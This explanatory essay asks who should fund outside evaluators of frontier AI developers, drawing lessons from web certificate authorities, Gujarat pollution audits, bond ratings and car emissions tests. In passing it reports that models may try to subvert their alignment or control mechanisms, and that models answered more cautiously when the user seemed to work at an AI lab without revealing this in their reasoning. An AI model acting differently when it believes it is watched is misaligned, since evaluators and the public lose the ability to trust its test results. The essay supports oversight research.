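# Who should pay third-party AI evaluators, and what web certificate authorities reveal

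## What are third-party AI evaluators and certificate authorities, and why compare them?

Third-party AI evaluators are outside organisations that test the models or examine the safety practices of AI developers, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Certificate authorities (CAs), which have existed for longer, issue the digital certificates that web browsers use to verify a website's identity. These help a bank's customer avoid typing a password into a fake copy of the bank's site. Both evaluators and CAs vouch for others to people who cannot check for themselves, and both are commonly paid by the party they examine.

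The question of who should pay AI evaluators became pressing in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to that of its staff. The heads of four other companies made similar calls within days. More than 100 researchers and practitioners responded with conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Who should choose and pay the evaluators remained unsettled. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and conceded that there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*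 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic is paying for the work itself, though the company holds that pooled or government money would be better.

### What an evaluator does

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four terms that people often use loosely. Verification means confirming one specific claim, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. An assessment includes verification, evaluation or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, who gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

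For funding, the most important distinction is between testing a model and auditing a company. In a model test, the evaluator gives the model tasks and measures what it does. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, both government bodies, have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. But a model can pass such tests even if thieves could steal it, managers pressure the safety team to sign off early, or the company is running something more dangerous internally. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the whole from such a part.

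An audit of practices examines those other matters. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such audit, in which staff from the non-profit AI lab spend six weeks on site reviewing the quality of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs on its own models. Some projects mix the two kinds of work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one in which a team of six spends four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms in training, evaluations and internal use.

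Third-party evaluators need access inside the company because much of the evidence cannot be made public. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so evaluators see it and publish their conclusions.

### What can weaken a check besides money

Auditors first need access to the company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none. He argued that auditors need access to people. The depth of access also limits how much a finding is worth. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", from level one, where the auditor takes much of what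 the company provides on trust, to level four, where the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that would affect the result. They place the best current practice at level one and think levels three and four are not yet feasible.

Time also limits evaluators. A short engagement may find little, and even a sound conclusion can become outdated within days or weeks if the developer retrains the model or changes the software around it. Skill is scarce too. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since a role without one goes unaudited. Transluce reported in August 2026 that frontier models behaved differently depending on who they thought the user was, which would be a difficulty even for an evaluator with unlimited funds. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work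 at an AI lab, and newer models no longer show in their visible reasoning that they have recognised anyone.

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of evaluators' work, and usually grant access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Anthropic reserves the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not to redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle, told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". She also expects evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff to grow too fond of them. In OpenAI's pilots, Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it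 independently, according to terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

The developer keeps most of this leverage no matter who pays the evaluator. An evaluator funded entirely by the government still needs a badge, a login and staff who are willing to talk from the developer, so changing who pays can remove one source of pressure and leave the rest in place.

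### What a web certificate proves

When a browser opens a bank's site, its request crosses networks it does not control, and a machine along the way could reply in the bank's place. To guard against this, the site uses public-key cryptography. It keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key, and only the holder of the private key can make signatures that the public key will verify. The browser must still find out whose public key it has received. A certificate is a small file that ties a public key to a domain name, such as bank.example, and carries the digital signature of a certificate authority (CA).

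According to Mozilla's *Secure website certificate*, a certificate assures visitors that the site's administrator controls the domain name and that nobody in between can read or alter the traffic. It doesn't assure them that the people behind the domain are honest. A swindler who registers a lookalike address can get a valid certificate for it.

### One certificate, from purchase to padlock

Suppose a shop wants to trade at shop.example. Its owner generates a pair of keys and sends the public one to a CA with a request for a certificate. The CA then tests whether the owner really controls the domain, typically by asking for a particular entry in the domain's address records or a particular file at a set place on the site. Software can do this without human help. If the test succeeds, the CA signs the certificate and the shop installs it. This is where money first changes hands: the shop pays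 the CA. (Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that lives on sponsorship and donations, charges nothing.)

The CA in turn hires and pays an auditor to examine its practices, because browser makers will not accept a CA that lacks regular audits. The auditor is often an accounting firm working under the WebTrust scheme.

Now a visitor arrives. The shop's server sends its certificate together with one or more intermediate certificates, which CAs use for daily signing so that they can keep their most valuable keys offline. The browser works upwards:

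1. It uses the public key in the intermediate certificate to check the signature on the shop's certificate.
2. It uses the key in the next certificate up to check the signature on the intermediate, and repeats this as often as necessary.
3. It stops when it reaches a root certificate, the top of the chain, that is already on its own list.

If a link is missing, or the root is not on the list, the check fails. Ping Identity, a security software company, describes the same sequence in its documentation. The browser also compares the domain name and the expiry date. If every check passes, it shows a padlock or similar sign. NetworkLessons' *Why do we trust a website certificate* traces its own site's certificate through an Amazon intermediate to a root named Starfield Class 2. No certificate sits above that root, and Windows accepts it because Microsoft put it on the list.

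The visitor has not chosen or paid anyone in this chain. This makes the visitor a relying party, someone who acts on an assessment they did not commission.

Their interests depend on whoever keeps the list. Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and Google each maintain one, as Venafi's *Trust stores and chains of trust* explains. Each sets its own requirements, but all demand audits and compliance with a common rulebook. A company's root program is the rules and staff it uses to decide which CAs its software will trust. Firefox uses Mozilla's list. Chrome uses its own, which CAs apply to join, except on iPhones, where Apple's policies prevent this, according to Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The browser maker pays neither the CA nor the auditor.

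### Why any CA can vouch for any domain

Nearly any CA on the list can issue a certificate that browsers will accept for any site in the world. Root programs seldom limit a CA to particular domains, because site owners can buy from any CA and the browser has no record of which one they chose. A domain owner can publish a record naming the CAs it permits. CAs must check this record before issuing a certificate, but browsers do not check it.

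In 2011, intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, and produced hundreds of fraudulent certificates (Zeltser, 2026, *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*). They used one that covered every address under google.com to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. Google's choice of its own CA did not protect those users, because their browsers also trusted DigiNotar. A similar but smaller case came to light in September 2025, when the Croatian CA Fina was found to have issued twelve unauthorised certificates for an internet service run by Cloudflare. People using Microsoft's Edge browser were exposed because Microsoft's list of trusted CAs included Fina.

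A shop that pays extra for a careful CA therefore gains little extra safety, since an attacker can go to the least careful CA on the browser's list. Because shops could not fix this by choosing better CAs, the main remedies were browser makers removing CAs from their lists (distrust) and public logs of certificates (Certificate Transparency).

### Two ways to map the web onto AI

Writers on AI evaluation have mostly looked to other industries for precedents. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and Brundage and colleagues point to financial auditors and product-testing laboratories. The web adds a case in which private companies that pay neither the assessed party nor the assessor decide whose assurance to accept. Zeltser thinks the patterns he finds there apply to any system in which people delegate trust. That is a broad claim,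 and for AI it matters a great deal which part of the web one compares it to, because an AI developer resembles a website in some respects and a CA in others.

| Role | Developer-as-website | Developer-as-CA |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed party, who pays | Website = AI developer | CA = AI developer |
| Assessor | CA = evaluator | CA's auditor = evaluator |
| Relying party | Web user = customer or public | Web user = customer or public |
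| Decides which assurance counts | Browser maker = nobody yet | Browser maker = nobody yet |

Comparing AI developers to website owners treats evaluators as sellers of approval who compete for customers. The comparison can show how competition affects rigour when every accepted assessor's approval counts the same and relying parties cannot tell a careful assessor from a careless one. It fits poorly in two ways. First, a CA's basic test is narrow and mechanical, such as checking that the right file is at the right address, and nothing in AI evaluation is as clear-cut. Second, an honest online shop would pass a strict check and mainly wants a cheap and quick one, whereas a developer about to release a model may have reason to fear the result. If competition weakens a check that most customers would pass anyway, the pressure on AI evaluators to be lenient ought to be stronger.

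Under the developer-as-CA mapping, the assessed party is a technically complicated organisation whose mistakes can harm people who aren't its customers. The Gmail users in Iran were not DigiNotar's customers, and people harmed by a misused AI model may not be its developer's. The auditor examines how the organisation runs, as an auditor of an AI developer's safety practices would. This mapping therefore helps show how well auditors hired by a CA detect its serious failures, and who finds the ones they miss. In the Fina case, Cloudflare's own alerts missed the certificates and an outside researcher caught them. This is the closer fit of the two mappings, but there is a large difference in rules and public visibility. CAs work under detailed written rules, and the certificates they issue can be logged for anyone to inspect. Embedded evaluators have no agreed standard even for what they may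 see, and a model that a developer uses only internally leaves no public trace.

Neither mapping includes a counterpart to the browser maker. A root program has power over CAs because a CA it excludes has almost nothing to sell. In October 2026 a researcher reported that anyone could recover eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA. Google and Mozilla blocked the affected certificates within hours and then dropped the root above them. Five days after the report, eMudhra announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep selling after a bad report. Changing that would require a gatekeeper, a party able to deny a failing firm something it needs. The state is one candidate, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes writing embedded evaluators into legislation.

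### Who could pay

Six kinds of payer are in play for AI:

- The developer pays an evaluator that it has picked itself, an arrangement known as auditee-pays.
- A philanthropist gives grants, so that evaluators can work without developers' fees.
- A common fund collects from many developers and pays evaluators through a body that no single developer controls.
- An insurer pays for an assessment before it prices or renews a developer's cover.
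- A customer, such as a bank or a hospital, pays for assurance about a model it means to use.
- The state buys evaluations with public money or employs evaluators of its own.

Whoever pays an evaluator does not have to be the one who chooses it. According to The Decoder, a framework that Anthropic has proposed would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, presumably other than the fee, and would have evaluators rated and assigned so that developers could not shop for a lenient one. The developer would still pay, but would have less say over who is hired. A CA, by contrast, both chooses and pays its auditor, though it must pick one that the root programs accept.

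## How does payment by the assessed party change what an assessor reports?

An assessor who hopes for more work from a client has a reason to go easy on that client. Future contracts matter more here than the current fee, which the client normally owes whatever the report says. A harsh report could lose the assessor those contracts, but an assessor who writes a lenient one risks being found out. Economists have studied how assessors weigh these risks in several trades, including factory audits, bond ratings and car exhaust tests.

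### A small model

Shading a report means making it kinder than the evidence warrants. An assessor who cares only about money will shade when:

(fall in the chance of renewal) × (value of future work) > (chance of being found out) × (cost of being found out)

The left side is what the assessor expects to lose by reporting honestly, and the right side is what it expects to lose by shading its report.

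In a hypothetical case, an AI evaluator finds a serious problem with a developer's model. The developer has a 90% chance of renewing the evaluator's contract after a favourable report and a 60% chance after a bad one, and renewal is worth $3 million to the evaluator. If the evaluator understates the problem to give a favourable report, there is a 5% chance that this is discovered, which would cost it $10 million in lost business and legal claims. The expected cost of reporting honestly is 0.30 × $3 million, or $0.9 million, while the expected cost of understating the problem is 0.05 × $10 million, or $0.5 million, so the evaluator can expect to be $0.4 million better off by understating it.

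If a second team back-checks the evaluator by repeating a sample of its tests, the chance of exposure doubles to 10%. Shading then has an expected cost of $1 million, so honesty is cheaper, even though the developer still chooses and pays the evaluator. The table shows further variations on the example.

| Invented case | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of shading | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
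| Starting case | $0.9m | $0.5m | Shading |
| Back-checks double the chance of exposure | $0.9m | $1.0m | Honesty |
| Back-checks, but a lenient rival cuts renewal after a bad report to 30% | $1.8m | $1.0m | Shading |
| Back-checks, but the client's future work is worth $9m | $2.7m | $1.0m | Shading |
| No back-checks, but the client has no say in renewal | $0 | $0.5m | Honesty |

In the last case, the evaluator loses nothing by giving an unfavorable report, even if the developer pays the bill. In this model, the damage comes more from the client's power to choose its assessor than from the payment itself. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a client who pays can also delay the fee, haggle over it or offer an extra payment.

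Assessors also have consciences, and many AI evaluators took up the work because the technology worries them. But letting clients choose their assessors can distort the results even if every assessor reports honestly. Suppose five evaluators sincerely disagree about how dangerous a model is. If the developer hires the one who has usually been least alarmed, the public gets the most reassuring of the five opinions, even though that evaluator believes it.

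### What competition and large clients add

Competition normally helps customers because firms must offer what customers want, but a customer paying for an assessment may want a pass. Once one assessor wins business by being lenient, stricter rivals must follow or lose clients, and standards can fall in a race to the bottom. This can happen even if nobody asks for a favour, provided that clients tend to choose whoever passed them last time and a pass from a lenient assessor is worth as much as one from a strict assessor, as was also the case with certificate authorities.

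Competition can also reduce what an assessor stands to lose if it is caught misreporting. Part of that loss is the future profit it would have earned with its reputation intact, and in a crowded market that profit is small.

Having only a few large clients creates a separate problem. A garage with a thousand customers can fail one car and lose little if the driver never returns. A frontier AI evaluator has perhaps half a dozen possible clients, and a single one may supply much of its income. Losing that client over a harsh report could close the organisation, and the other developers may take note of the report. However, a prominent developer that has publicly promised outside evaluation will face awkward questions if it drops an evaluator just after a bad report.

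### The experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired, then measured how honest the auditors' reports were and how much the plants polluted.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year and sent readings to the regulator. Under the rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while properly auditing a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that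 price, some auditors presumably did not take all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment:** each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
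- **Payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit.
- **Back-checks:** staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

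Near the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old rules to check the ordinary auditors' accuracy. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit and that 73% were in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% of plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

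Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 in the second year), and these firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the change did not come from recruiting better auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, while the back-checks put only 14% there.

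About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings). Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the regulator usually reserved its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants many times over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest auditor. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14, though they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

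In terms of the model, random assignment removed the reward for leniency, back-checks raised the chance of exposure, and bonuses meant that inaccurate auditors earned less. But the researchers tested these parts together, and the sample was too small to test each alone. There are hints that the bonuses and back-checks each had an effect. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonuses began, and auditors who had recently had a back-check reported more accurately even at plants under the old rules. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher fees without reporting more accurately, and even with checks, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win repeat business unless they were randomly assigned.

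The experiment cannot show that pooled money by itself makes assessors honest. It also did not test whether plants would pay into a pool, because the researchers raised the money themselves. The new rules did not bring in plants that avoided the audit altogether, and between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group filed no report in a given year. The researchers tentatively estimated the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they followed the scheme for only two years and warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

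### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses that gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, before and after S&P's switch.

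While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, or $51,000 a year per issue in 1974 dollars. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in the economy cannot easily explain the rise.

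*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* points out that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more non-public information, which may justify a higher rating. But Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees or had more to gain from a better grade. Better information should have affected other ratings too, so the pattern fits a conflict of interest better. However, the study compares the agencies' ratings with each other, so it cannot show which agency was more accurate.

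A long relationship between assessor and client seems to have a similar effect. Mählmann (2011) found, in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, that firms that had dealt with an agency for longer had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. The advantage was larger for firms with more reason to manipulate what they told the agency or to press it for a higher rating. Embedded evaluators may face the same problem, because their usefulness depends on staying long enough to understand a developer from within.

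Charging the users of ratings has not reliably made ratings stricter or more accurate. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou) compared three agencies that charge issuers with one, Egan-Jones, that charges investors. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds offering higher yields. Some investors want these bonds but face rules that make poorly rated ones costly to hold, so they too can gain from a generous rating.

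### Competition among raters and garages

Moody's and S&P long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Between 1997 and 2007, Fitch's share of ratings in the typical industry grew from under a tenth to about a third, though it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

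Where Fitch gained market share, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less informative to investors. In one estimate, where Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

Fitch did not pick its industries at random, so something else might explain the pattern. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's growth did not track demand for debt or industry profits. They also found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, which suggests that default had not simply become harder to foresee. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for hidden differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

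Research on government bonds is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. It also reports that regulatory pressure made agencies less tempted to inflate ratings. The evidence that competition corrupts credit ratings is therefore disputed, and it would be unwise to base AI policy on it.

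Car testing provides firmer evidence. New York State requires emissions tests and licenses private garages to perform them at a fixed price, $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. With the type of car, its age, its mileage and the neighbourhood held constant, each extra competitor within a fifth of a mile raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, this means that for each extra competitor, roughly one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

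Garages were not placed at random, so this too is observational evidence, but some details are hard to explain without leniency. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect appeared in older cars, for which the rules made cheating easier, but hardly at all in newer ones. Recently opened garages, which had to win customers from established rivals, responded to competition much more strongly than the rest.

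The garages' motive to pass cars came largely from repair business rather than the test fee. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer's repairs could be worth over $2,000 a year. An AI evaluator that also sells consulting or software to developers would likewise risk losing far more than the evaluation contract if it reported poor results.

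### When reputation keeps an assessor honest

Defenders of client payment reply that an assessor's reputation is its main asset. If investors stopped believing Moody's, no issuer would pay for its ratings. Becker and Milbourn quote the head of Moody's making this argument: "we are in a business where reputational capital is more important".

Even Gujarat offers some evidence that reputation can reward accuracy when the assessed party pays. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied 17 auditors whom plants had chosen for themselves under the old rules. Most understated pollution, the worst by 1.5 standard deviations, but a few were accurate and had stayed in business. Auditors in the upper part of the quality range seemed to earn about 12% more than those in the lower part, though with so few auditors this could be chance. Plants that used better auditors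 also suffered fewer costly penalties. The most likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired auditors with a good name to reassure the regulator, whose head said it knew which auditors were good and which were bad.

Reputation can therefore discipline an assessor only if its errors come to light reasonably soon, people can trace them to the assessor, and whoever chooses the assessor cares about them. New York's garages met none of these conditions well. Nobody traces a polluting car back to the mechanic who passed it, and a driver whose car would fail doesn't want a strict mechanic. Rating agencies' errors are easier to trace because their names are on the ratings, but defaults are rare and may come years later. In Gujarat, the regulator's knowledge made accurate audits somewhat useful to clean plants, but most auditors kept understating pollution for the others.

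### Which conditions hold for AI?

None of these studies looked at AI evaluators, so their relevance to AI depends on how closely the circumstances match. Errors in some claims surface much sooner than errors in others. If an evaluator reports that a public chatbot refuses to explain how to carry out an attack, thousands of users can test that the same afternoon. If it reports that a developer's internal models do not try to undermine their own training, a mistake might stay hidden for years, and the company would hold the evidence. Reputation is a much weaker safeguard for the second kind of claim, which is the kind embedded evaluators exist to examine.

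Blame is also hard to assign. Developers keep changing their models, so after an accident an evaluator can fairly say that it tested a different version. It may also be able to say that it never saw the relevant documents. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders can seldom tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. They want audit reports to state the scope, the level of assurance and the conditions under which the conclusions hold, all in a standard structure. That would make it easier to distinguish an evaluator's error from a later change to the model.

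Developers differ in how much they want an accurate evaluation. One with good safety practices may want a demanding evaluator, just as a clean plant in Gujarat wanted a respected auditor. But the plant was trying to impress a regulator that could shut it down, and AI developers don't yet have such a regulator to impress. A developer that expects a bad result has a strong incentive to look for a more lenient evaluator. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. They also propose disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

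Many evaluators also want the respect of researchers and philanthropists, and losing it could ruin a non-profit. This makes the consequences worse if misreporting is discovered, but does little to increase the chance of discovery. Back-checks increased that chance in Gujarat. The closest proposal for AI comes from Brundage and colleagues, who recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analysis of the quality of audits.

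A back-check would work best where a second team can repeat the original measurement. The team can take a pollution reading again at the same chimney, and it can repeat many model tests nearly as well, provided the developer keeps the exact version of the model and gives the second team the same access. An audit of safety practices is harder to repeat because it relies more on interviews and judgement, and staff who have answered one team's questions can prepare for the next. The second team could still examine the first team's notes and the documents behind them, but only with the developer's permission.

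## Who pays for outside evaluation of AI today, and what protects the findings?

AI developers themselves run most of the tests they report. The best count comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It started with 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. It traced every evaluation cited in the cards to whoever carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, 68% were the developer's own.

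That leaves roughly 165. Few outside organisations appeared in the cards, the same ones recurred from developer to developer, and some took money from developers they helped to evaluate. Their funders were also a small, recurring set of philanthropists, companies and governments. The pattern of funding was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if funders had picked evaluators at random.

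The map can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. It understates the developers' share if evaluators leave out developers' fees or free computing, and makes evaluators' funding look too concentrated if they leave out many small donors. A grant that passes through a pooled fund may appear under the fund's name, which hides the original donor. Because developers write the system cards, the count omits any outside test that a developer chose not to cite.

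Outsiders also publish much work that no system card cites. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined how 186 developer release reports and 248 third-party sources covered subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It found the developers' own reporting sparse and often superficial. The 68% therefore describes only the evidence developers cite when they release a frontier model, and the share for AI evaluation as a whole may be quite different.

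Developers could provide fuller disclosure in their existing system cards. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist to add to them. Its six headings include who the auditor is, what access the auditor had and what protected the integrity of the process.

### How evaluators earn their living

METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, is funded mainly by donations. The donors it lists include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled funds and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

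METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The ban on employees' gifts is newer than the practice of refusing company money. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that METR was open to such gifts if they came from people outside senior decision-making roles and made up less than half of its funding. As worded, the ban does not cover former employees or investors who hold shares in a developer.

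METR's claim also doesn't cover help in kind. Developers give it what it calls "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small units of text by which companies meter the use of a model. Barnes counted this free access among METR's conflicting incentives, because several developers kept it up even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. METR's staff at Anthropic now also have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a developer withdrew its tokens, METR could in principle buy its own, but it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model.

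Apollo Research, which takes fees, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, and that until better mechanisms are ready, whoever commissions the work should generally pay the market price. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. It takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation. These rules deal with bribes and shareholdings, but they can't stop a developer from taking its next contract elsewhere.

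Accenture is far larger than either, and evaluation is a sideline for it. Its specialist AI unit, Faculty, will lead the work at Anthropic, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic expects each company to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. Accenture could easily survive losing Anthropic as an evaluation client, which a small evaluator might not. But it also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and Stanciuc reports that it is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An unfavourable report could embarrass Accenture in front of customers to whom it recommended Anthropic's products.

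Some organisations mix these sources. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, does paid projects for industry and charges at least what consultants would, to avoid subsidising its partners. It puts the profits into its mission, mainly public research, and promises to disclose industry sponsorship. It also invests some of its funds in a portfolio that includes semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it a small stake in the industry's success.

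### What developers promised and what evaluators asked for

Under Amodei's September 2026 pledge, embedded evaluators would verify that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produces them. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella made similar calls. Anthropic then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

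In October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun work with access like an employee's. The company was also using the outside evaluator SecureBio and was in early talks with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff moved in and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September is the fullest statement of what evaluators want in return for lending their names to such arrangements. Many of its signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain from demand for their services, though others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, do not. The letter sets five conditions, most of which contain several demands. The table compares these demands with the payment model, in which an assessor weighs the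 future work it could lose by being honest against the risk of being caught slanting its report.

| Demand in the letter | What it changes in the model | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings | Nothing, since the model already assumes a fixed fee | The hope of future work |
| Full editorial control for the evaluator | Nothing, but it stops the developer from rewriting the report | The evaluator's own reasons to soften it |
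| No other significant business with the developer | Lowers the value of future work | The value of the next evaluation contract |
| Several evaluators, free to disclose disagreements | Raises the chance of being found out | The developer's power to choose all of them |
| Published methods, findings and terms | Raises the chance of being found out | Evidence the developer may redact |
| Protection from retaliatory lawsuits | Removes a cost of honesty that the model omits | Quiet non-renewal |
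| Funding that survives a bad report | Shrinks the financial loss from non-renewal | Who pays, and who grants access |
| Access equal to that of senior staff | No term directly, though the evaluator can find more | The developer's power to end the access |

The ban on other business could make honesty less expensive for an evaluator than shading its findings. In the invented case from the payment model, an evaluator with $9 million of future work at stake faced an expected cost of $2.7 million for honesty and $1 million for shading, even with back-checks in place. If $6 million of that work were consulting, the ban would reduce the expected cost of honesty to $0.9 million, just below the cost of shading.

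On a plain reading, Accenture would struggle to meet this condition because it is such a large customer of Anthropic. Anthropic announced the partnership on the day the letter came out. Anthropic's definition of independence, published the following month, rules out evaluators that hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A consulting firm can meet that definition fairly easily and still have a good deal of business to protect.

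Funding that continues after a bad report would change the evaluator's incentives more than anything else the letter demands, but the letter is vague about how to arrange it. The signatories ask for "funding mechanisms that give them confidence they will remain funded", without naming a payer or saying how long the money should last. A developer could satisfy this wording by paying for a three-year contract in advance, but the evaluator would again be under pressure to avoid a bad report as the third year ended.

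The signatories' example of how to write down such conditions is AEF-1, a standard that defines terms for outside evaluations. They cite Transluce, SecureBio and METR as early adopters. METR's case is the most instructive because METR has described in unusual detail how its terms worked.

### When the evaluator needs access more than money

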